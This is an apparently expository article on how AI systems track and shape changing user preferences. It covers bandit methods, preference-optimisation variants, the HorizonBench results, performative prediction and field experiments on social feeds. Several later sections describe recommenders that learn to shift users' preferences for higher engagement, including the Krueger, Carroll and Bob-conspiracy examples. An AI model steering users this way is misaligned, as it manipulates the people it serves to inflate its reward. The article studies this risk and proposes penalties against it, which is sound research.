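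| Convex, exact gradients | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ | Path length $P_T$ |

The path length in the last row is $P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$, the total distance the comparison strategy moves. Gradient descent can reach that rate if its step size suits the path length, but nobody knows the path length in advance. Zhang, Lu and Zhou therefore run several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and average their outputs, giving more weight to the copies that have done better. Six copies are enough for 1,000 rounds.

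Under all these rates, if Marta's tastes keep changing at a constant speed, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the regret. The loss per round then never shrinks to zero, however long the assistant knows her and whatever algorithm it uses. But these rates are for the worst case, in which her tastes change at the worst possible times. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) adds a second budget, for the noise in the rewards, and finds much lower regret in some cases where the budgets are small, so a user who reacts consistently is easier to follow.

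### Windows, discounts and alarms

The simplest way to follow a changing user is a sliding window, which averages the results of only the last $w$ interactions. Suppose again that Marta's approval rate for meat dishes falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Before the fall, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/w}$, which is about 0.09 for a window of 20 and 0.03 for a window of 200. After $n$ interactions following the fall, the window holds $n$ new results and $w-n$ old ones, so the expected estimate is $0.8-0.5\,n/w$. It reaches 0.5, the approval rate for lentils, when $n=0.6w$. That takes 12 interactions with the short window and 120 with the long one, which is more than two years if the assistant offers one meat dish a week.

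A window of five would react after three dishes, but its estimate would be below 0.5 about 6% of the time even if nothing had changed. Dishonest accounts could also fill it more easily.

Discounting fades old data out gradually. If $r_s$ is 1 when Marta approved a meat dish in round $s$ and 0 when she rejected it, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_t=\frac{\sum_s \gamma^{\,t-s}\,r_s}{\sum_s \gamma^{\,t-s}}$$

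where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a result loses weight. The table compares discounts and windows with the same standard errors, assuming a long history and a meat dish every round.

| Method | Standard error before the change | Interactions until the expected estimate is 0.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 | 0.09 | 12 |
| Discount, $\gamma=0.905$ | 0.09 | 10 |
| Window of 200 | 0.03 | 120 |
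| Discount, $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.03 | 92 |

Discounting reacts sooner than the window because the newest results count most, but it takes longer to adjust fully. After 20 new interactions, the window of 20 contains no old data and its expected estimate is 0.30, while the expected estimate under the matching discount is still 0.37.

Both methods also need a way to retry dishes that the assistant has dropped. Garivier and Moulines add a bonus to each option's estimate, and the bonus grows as the amount of recent data on that option falls. The bonus for a dish that Marta rejected long ago will eventually be large enough that the assistant offers it again.

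The difficulty is choosing $w$ or $\gamma$. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) sets $\gamma=1-\tfrac14\sqrt{\Upsilon/T}$, where $\Upsilon$ is the number of changes over $T$ rounds. This gives $\gamma=0.95$ for 20 changes in 500 rounds and $0.984$ for 10 changes in 2,500. But the rule depends on $\Upsilon$, and a provider rarely knows in advance how many times a customer will change her mind.

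Change detection avoids this by keeping all the data until a statistical test signals a change, and only then starting again. One common test, CuSum, keeps a running score:

$$S_t=\max\Big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(r_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(r_t)}\Big)$$

The fraction compares how probable Marta's latest reaction is under the new and old approval rates. If the new rate is 0.3 and the old rate is 0.8, each rejection adds $\log(0.7/0.2)\approx1.25$ to the score and each approval subtracts 0.98, though the score can't fall below zero. If the alarm goes off at 5, four rejections in a row trigger it. After a real change the score rises by 0.58 per dish on average, so the alarm takes roughly nine dishes. If Marta still likes meat, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 148 dishes.

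That beats the window of 20, but only because the test was given the right new rate. Generalised likelihood ratio tests don't need to be given the rate because they search over possible rates and times of change, but they need more data. *DARLING* (2026) describes recent work that combines such tests with exploration, giving guarantees that don't require knowing the number or timing of changes. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) adds a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration to an ordinary bandit algorithm, and reports consistent gains over rival methods in nine kinds of bandit problem. The exploration is necessary because a detector can't detect a change in an option that the algorithm never tries.

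A method with a good theoretical guarantee may still not work at a realistic scale. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, studied MASTER, which achieves the best possible rate of regret without knowing how much change to expect. They proved that its tests for change can't trigger in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, which is about 24 million years if each round is a weekly shop. In their simulations, methods built on dedicated change detection consistently outperformed MASTER.

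### Old preferences in the training data

The same problem arises when a developer trains a language model on comparisons collected over a long period. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives an old comparison the same weight as a new one, so if people have changed their minds, it treats the disagreement as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to the DPO loss:

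$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i),\qquad h_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}$$

Here $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers to request $x_i$, $t_i$ is the time of the comparison, $T$ is the present, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The quantity $h_i$ measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than the starting model did. With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value in most of the language model experiments, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

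Son and colleagues tested the method, NS-DPO, on Llama-2-7B. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and switched partway to an automatic judge with different preferences. When the switch came late and the judges disagreed on most pairs, ordinary DPO mainly learned the old judge's preferences, while NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting the new judge's choices. In another experiment, opinions drifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the date into the prompt barely helped. When preferences stayed the same, the discount did no harm.

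In a simplified class of models, the theoretical bound on error when preferences drift shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard methods when preferences are stable. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data when preferences drift, but four times as much when they are stable.

The experiments support discounting when preferences have shifted, but no real person changed their mind in any of them. In one set, the researchers also calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a deployed system wouldn't know. The discount also depends only on the age of the evidence. If Marta mentioned a nut allergy once, two years ago, the system would discount it along with the old evidence about chicken.

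Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference, work on the opposite problem of keeping old preferences while a model learns new ones. They change the DPO loss to

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\sigma(h))^2\log\sigma(h)$$

The extra factor is 0.81 for a pair that the model still gets badly wrong ($\sigma(h)=0.1$) and 0.01 for one it reliably gets right ($\sigma(h)=0.9$), so training concentrates on what the model hasn't learned. The method also mixes saved examples from earlier tasks into the training data for each new task. After each task, it removes small, probably noisy parts of the weight update and halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates.

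LifeAlign trained Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets in turn, covering areas such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The final score, averaged over three measures, was 37.7, compared with 22.3 for plain sequential training, 32.2 for replaying old examples alone, and 38.0 for training on all six datasets at once. By the end, plain sequential training had lost an average of 13.4 points on earlier tasks, while LifeAlign had gained 0.9.

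These results show that a model can learn a new kind of preference without losing the others, but the experiments don't test reversals, where a new preference contradicts an old one. LifeAlign's safeguards might hinder such a change. The saved examples would include Marta's old approvals of chicken, and an update to remove that preference from the model would probably overlap with the update that taught it. A shopping assistant needs to forget the preference for chicken and remember the allergy, but neither method can distinguish outdated information from information that still applies.

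### Do assistants notice?

Until recently, few benchmarks tested whether models keep up with changing preferences. *BeliefShift* (2026) criticises two well-known memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, for measuring whether a model remembers what users said but not whether it takes into account that they may since have changed their minds. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) checks whether an answer contains the new value of a changed fact, but scores this separately from following a user's preferences. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations and lists preference drift among the things current models handle poorly.

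*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without saying which ones changed. In one example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. The model reads the history and chooses which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

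The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which can happen because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

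That excess is small, and most of it comes from histories generated by OpenAI's o3, one of three models used to generate them. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors on the o3 histories, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets. Average accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The tested models did badly on both, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how they handle change in particular.

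A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. Li, Paranjape and colleagues asked two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences, using different versions of the evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model reads before answering | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
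| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the new preference | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history didn't help, so its length wasn't the main obstacle. One plain sentence from the user improved results by 22 and 11 points, but GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time, so noticing a change and applying it are separate difficulties.

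The last row shows that both models did worse with their notes than with the conversations, even though the researchers told them to write down any preference that had changed. This matters for assistants that rely on memory files. Searching the history with a standard keyword search also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences, from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have. A conversation about a promotion has few words in common with a question about how to give advice.

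People can usually make these inferences. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 items. But an event doesn't always change preferences. The researchers also followed 160 people for 13 weeks, asking them to rate six relevant preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a shift of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six ratings. Some of that movement may be noise, since the estimate leaves out cancelled and delayed events, which could have shown how much ratings move without the event. So when a user mentions a promotion, an assistant has better reason to ask whether their preferences have changed than to assume they have.

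### Asking instead of guessing

Suppose Marta rejects meat dishes three weeks in a row. She may have become vegetarian, which calls for a lasting change to her profile. Or a vegetarian friend may be staying with her, in which case her own taste hasn't changed and the assistant should remember what she wants when this friend visits. She may be avoiding meat for a while after an illness, or the rejections may be chance. If she approves 80% of meat dishes, the chance that she rejects any particular three in a row is only 0.8%, but the chance of at least one such run in a year of weekly offers is about 28%.

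All four explanations produce the same three rows in the log. More weeks of data will soon rule out chance, but they won't distinguish a new diet from a friend's long visit until the friend leaves. A statistical test can therefore show that Marta's behaviour has changed, but not what the assistant should do about it. Marta can settle this by telling the assistant whether to stop suggesting meat altogether or just for now.

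The assistant should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from interrupting the user. Suppose a wrong guess in either direction has a loss of 1, a question has a loss of 0.2, and Marta answers accurately. If the assistant guesses the more likely explanation, its expected loss is the probability of the other one, so asking is better whenever the probability that she is vegetarian is between 20% and 80%. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the assistant should therefore ask after the first or second time she removes chicken (21% and 57%). After the third time (87%), it can stop offering chicken without asking. If the wrong dish could make her ill, it should ask at a much lower probability.

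Inferring preferences works better than asking about them when evidence is plentiful and mistakes do little harm. A video app gets dozens of reactions an hour, and a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, so constant questions would be worse than the errors they prevent. Marta's assistant sees only one basket a week and spends her money on each guess, so it has more reason to ask. Its reward still needs a penalty for questions, or it may learn to ask too often, as Cursor's coding model did.

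Answers go out of date too. People tend to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more closely than they will, which economists call projection bias. "No more meat" is good evidence about her next few baskets but weaker evidence about next year's, so the assistant should store the date with the answer and check again when her behaviour stops matching it.

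## How recommender systems shape the preferences they learn from

A new diet or a visiting friend changes what Marta buys, regardless of what her assistant does. But a system that chooses what people see can also change what they want, and then learn from the changed preferences. Preference influence is the part of preference drift that the system causes.

Most of the evidence on how learning systems shape user preferences comes from recommender systems, where the feedback loop is easy to follow. A ranking determines what people see, which affects what they click on and, over time, what they like. The developer then trains the next ranking model on those clicks.

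### Three effects behind the same clicks

Suppose the assistant underestimates how much Marta likes mushrooms and almost stops offering them. She will buy fewer, for any of three reasons.

A customer can't buy mushrooms she isn't offered, so her purchase data may be biased even if her taste hasn't changed. A model that treats the missing purchases as a sign of dislike will offer her even fewer mushrooms.

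Narrowed exposure means that she sees fewer kinds of food. This happens even if the model predicts her tastes perfectly, when it always offers her five favourites.

Finally, her tastes may change. After a year of lentils she may have learned to cook them well and lost interest in mushrooms.

The provider can measure exposure by counting what it offers. To distinguish biased data from changed tastes, it could offer Marta a random selection for a few weeks. If she buys mushrooms at the old rate as soon as they reappear, only the data were wrong. Exploration corrects biased data, and a rule about variety widens exposure. Changed tastes are harder to address, because the provider must decide whether to serve the old preferences or the new ones.

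### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which amounts to

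$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $Z$ is a data point and $\ell$ is the loss. Each new model minimises the loss on data that arose under the previous one.

Suppose Marta's interest in ready-made soup is 1 without the system and $1+0.5\,\theta$ with it, where $\theta$ is the system's estimate of her interest. Her interest rises with the estimate because a higher estimate leads to more recommendations, and she grows fonder of what she sees. The provider starts with an estimate of 0 and repeatedly replaces it with the interest it has just measured.

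| Estimate in use | Marta's interest | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| 2 (limit) | 2 | 0 |

The estimate settles at 2, where retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. The provider sees the model's error halve with every update until it passes every accuracy test. But Marta's interest in soup has doubled, and no test on current data can detect this because the data don't show what she would have wanted without the system.

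Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature the loss has. When the model changes, the best model for the resulting data moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as much. If that factor is below 1, each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the one before. For squared error $\beta=\gamma$, so the factor is just $\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 for Marta. If her interest were $1+1.5\,\theta$ instead, the estimates would run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing.

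A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk as a model's expected loss on the data that its own use produces, $\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$. In one of their examples, with numbers added here for illustration, a group of users clicks 60% of the time when the system predicts 50%, and each point added to the prediction raises the real rate by a quarter of a point. Retraining settles at a prediction of 63.3%, which matches the real rate. But performative risk, measured by squared error, is lowest when the system predicts 70% and the real rate is 65%. The prediction is then five points too high, but it moves the click rate further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict. A developer who fully accounted for the system's influence but cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the model that influences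 users more.

The two kinds of solution are close together when the influence is weak and the loss is well behaved, but they can also be very far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer releases it. Under that assumption, Marta's interest in soup would drop back to 1 if the provider stopped recommending it, but real people's interests may not return to their earlier levels.

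### Interests that feed on themselves

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models how one user's interest changes over time. It distinguishes the "echo chamber", in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens an interest, from the "filter bubble", in which the system shows only a limited selection. It calls the process degenerate if the user's interest can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

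In their simplest version, each time the system shows an item, the user's interest $\mu$ changes to

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b$$

With $k=-0.1$ and $b=0.2$, interest settles at 2 whatever its starting value, as it might for someone who tires of things they see too often. With $k=0.1$, interest grows without limit, by about 10% at each showing once it is large. So whether a feed pushes people to extremes depends on the sign of $k$, which we can learn only from data on real people.

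Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user whose interest in many items reinforced itself. The recommender chose 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item shifted the user's interest in it slightly, and ignoring the item shifted that interest by the same amount in the other direction. With every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicking reinforced most.

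A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than two bandit algorithms that had to learn by trial and error. Random exploration usually slowed the process, but a little of it could speed it up by finding items that reinforced the user's interests even more. The best remedy combined continual exploration with a steadily growing supply of new items, so that the system never had to show any one of them too often. A news site can add new items more easily than a supermarket can, but even a news site can't keep adding new topics.

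### When changing the user pays

In those simulations, the recommender changes its user as a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training would reward a system for causing such changes. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing people's interests or by driving some users away. If everyone who likes mushrooms leaves Marta's provider, average demand for mushrooms falls although nobody's taste has changed.

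A recommender judged on accuracy can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Developers often assume that a system trained only on the next click can't learn to make users more predictable, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this assumption with a small game. An agent that cooperates loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next round, so an agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate.

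Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to cooperate. They often did when population-based training was added, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round received its reward when the copies were compared, so selection favoured it, even though no copy's own training was based on future rewards.

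A simulated news recommender produced a similar result. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests and the make-up of its audience also changed faster. Only recommenders with accuracy above about 60% showed this extra shift. The experiment shows that changing the training method can strengthen a recommender's effects on its users while the stated objective stays the same. It doesn't show that real articles have such effects, because the simulation assumed them.

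Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a product for a month and keep the one with the best figures. Even if each version is trained only to predict the next click, this comparison can favour a version that has made its users easier to please.

As a remedy, the researchers moved the copies between separate environments so that no copy benefited from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

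### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to estimate a recommender's influence before releasing it:

1. Train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how users' preferences develop.
2. Use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender.
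3. Compare the result with preferences that seem safe. One candidate is what users wanted at the start. Another is their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would develop if the recommendations were random.
4. Train the recommender to do well by all of these preferences.

The objective in the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat r(u_t^{\pi})+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0,\pi)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}},\pi)\,\big]$$

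All three terms score the items users choose under recommender $\pi$. The first uses their preferences at the time of the choice, the second uses their initial preferences $u_0$, and the third uses their natural preferences $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. A recommender that made Marta like soup in order to sell it to her would score high on the first term and low on the other two.

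Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, which created an incentive for a recommender to steer users towards them. The table compares myopic recommenders, which optimise only for the next choice, with long-horizon ones, which use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. Higher scores are better.

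| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty made the recommendations valuable by that measure and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though it is about 30%, which few companies would accept without pressure.

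A real provider can't observe users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained and scored long-horizon recommenders using only the model learned from past data. When they checked the results against the true preferences, the penalised recommender still scored far higher than the unpenalised one, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than double the true figure, which made that recommender look much less harmful than it was.

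The choice of safe preferences is also open to dispute. A random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever the catalogue contains. If a recipe the assistant suggested first interested Marta in vegetarian food, the penalty would count against a change she is glad of. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless shifts, and would treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate.

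### What happens to real people

Simulations show what would happen if people responded to recommendations in an assumed way. Field experiments test whether people do respond that way, though most measure political attitudes, which are easier to survey than tastes in videos or food.

For several years, the main studies found no effect on users' attitudes. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related experiments removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and they found no effect on polarisation either.

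In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no significant effect on these views. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one).

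The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists, and people newly exposed to it began to follow them. Users keep getting posts from those accounts after they switch the algorithm off. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of newly exposed users than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

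This is evidence against the assumption that a model's influence disappears when the model is removed. It also means a provider could switch off its recommender for some long-standing users, find no change and wrongly conclude that it had never influenced them. A fairer comparison requires people who have not yet used the recommender. However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could explain some of the asymmetry.

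*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the ranking itself, using a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives that, for example, promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

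Stray and colleagues had preregistered ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result was significant only at the 5% level, so it could be a fluke. But it is close to the 2.1-point change in an earlier ten-day experiment on X that moved hostile political posts down the feed. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Even if the rankings did reduce polarisation, participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

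These experiments compare one feed with another, but don't follow a ranking as it retrains on the behaviour of people it has changed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer, with a controlled experiment in which popularity feeds back into the ranking. Together, personalising the ranking and rewarding engagement increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

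The table shows which of the three effects each kind of evidence can detect.

| Evidence | Biased data about unchanged tastes | Narrowed exposure | Changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations by Jiang and colleagues, Krueger and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues | Possible in principle, since true tastes are known | Yes | Only in the form the researchers assumed |
| Meta experiments, 2020 | No | Yes | Political attitudes, in people already exposed |
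| Gauthier and colleagues | No | Yes, from recorded feeds | Political attitudes and choice of accounts |
| Stray and colleagues | No | Yes, on desktop computers | Political attitudes |
| *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* | No | Yes | Not separately from what people consumed |

The field experiments can't detect biased data because none of them compares the platform's estimate of a person's tastes with what that person picks from a random selection. Only platforms could easily run that test.

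### Do "not interested" buttons work?

Users can try to correct a feed that has gone wrong, but the evidence on how well YouTube's controls work looks contradictory at first. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes automated test accounts that watched videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. But according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, a Mozilla experiment found that the same button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

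The experiments measured different things. The test accounts had a single, newly acquired interest and repeatedly rejected it, whereas the 22,722 volunteers in Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* had their own viewing histories and rejected whatever they disliked. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Mozilla counted later recommendations, on the homepage or in the sidebar, that resembled the rejected video. Even the most effective kind of feedback prevented fewer than half of such recommendations. The button therefore seems to work for someone who presses it persistently about one topic, and much less well in ordinary use.

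Many people don't use the button. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users that accompanied the test-account study, 44% didn't know it existed. Mozilla's one-click button roughly doubled the rate of feedback, from 23 to 50 responses per 1,000 videos, excluding the heaviest users. It didn't significantly change how many videos people watched, so a company would lose little by making its controls easier to find.

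TikTok users have complained that the app's "Not Interested" button doesn't remember their preferences. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) set out to test that claim in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Levi Kaplan told Northeastern Global News (2026). They had test accounts watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies with identical histories to compare different responses. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others marked each video on the topic as "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared, and the button usually worked better than skipping.

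Some copies then stopped objecting and watched the topic again when it appeared. Many soon had feeds full of it, more often when the topic was cooking or fitness than when it was sports betting. TikTok's algorithm was giving this recent behaviour more weight than the earlier explicit requests, as a short window or a steep discount on older data would, rather than simply ignoring those requests. Test accounts have no tastes of their own, so the experiment measures exposure and can't show how the returning videos would affect a person.

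How long an objection should last depends on what the user meant by it. Mozilla points out that people may see "Don't recommend channel" as an instruction and "Not interested" as an expression of taste. If Marta rejects wine because she prefers beer, her assistant can treat this as evidence of her taste and let later purchases outweigh it. If she is trying to stop drinking, the assistant shouldn't start offering her wine again because she bought one bottle in a bad week. She needs a control that stays in force until she lifts it.

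## Whose preferences count when the system can change them

Suppose Marta has told her assistant never to offer her wine, and then in a bad week she tells it to start offering wine again. She gave the first instruction with weeks like this one in mind, but the new request is hers too. The assistant can't decide which one to follow just by predicting her preferences better, since it may already know exactly what she wanted then and what she wants now. The choice is even harder if the assistant helped to change her mind.

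### A decision process with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. The policy should collect as much reward as possible over a number of steps called the horizon. The same reward function scores every step, so this description assumes the user's judgement never changes.

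Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts, $\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states of the world, such as what is in Marta's fridge.
- $\Theta$ is the set of reward parameters. Each $\theta$ stands for a state of mind, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the user judges the system.
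- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to world state $s'$ and state of mind $\theta'$ together.
- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the rating that a user in state of mind $\theta$ gives to a step.

The system's action affects the next $\theta$, so it can change the standard by which the user judges the system. The user can also rate the same step differently in different states of mind, so "maximise the reward" no longer has a single meaning.

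Even if a developer treats $\theta$ as part of the state and uses an ordinary decision process, someone still has to decide whether to judge Friday's wine by Marta's rating on Friday, in January or next month.

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy earns more reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the user could reach. The choice between two identical bags of lentils isn't ambiguous if Marta would prefer the cheaper one in any state of mind, but the choice about wine is.

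To define influence, they compare the system with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the user if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $H$ is the horizon. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user. This definition includes side effects, so the system doesn't have to aim at changing anyone.

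The difficulty is deciding what counts as inaction. Studies of social media have compared feeds with chronological order, random recommendations and no platform. For Marta's assistant, inaction could mean repeating last week's basket or leaving her to shop alone. The same assistant might count as influencing her when compared with one of these baselines but not the other.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

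In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state of mind for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. His ratings are:

| Bob's state of mind | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time. He starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100.

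| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for always influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays from a horizon of three steps. The first exposure costs 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later one gains 90.

Bob's higher ratings as a conspiracy theorist show that he is better off only if the two Bobs use the same scale. If natural Bob learned how the system adds up scores, he could change his −100 to −10,000. Influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and the method has no rule for where this should stop.

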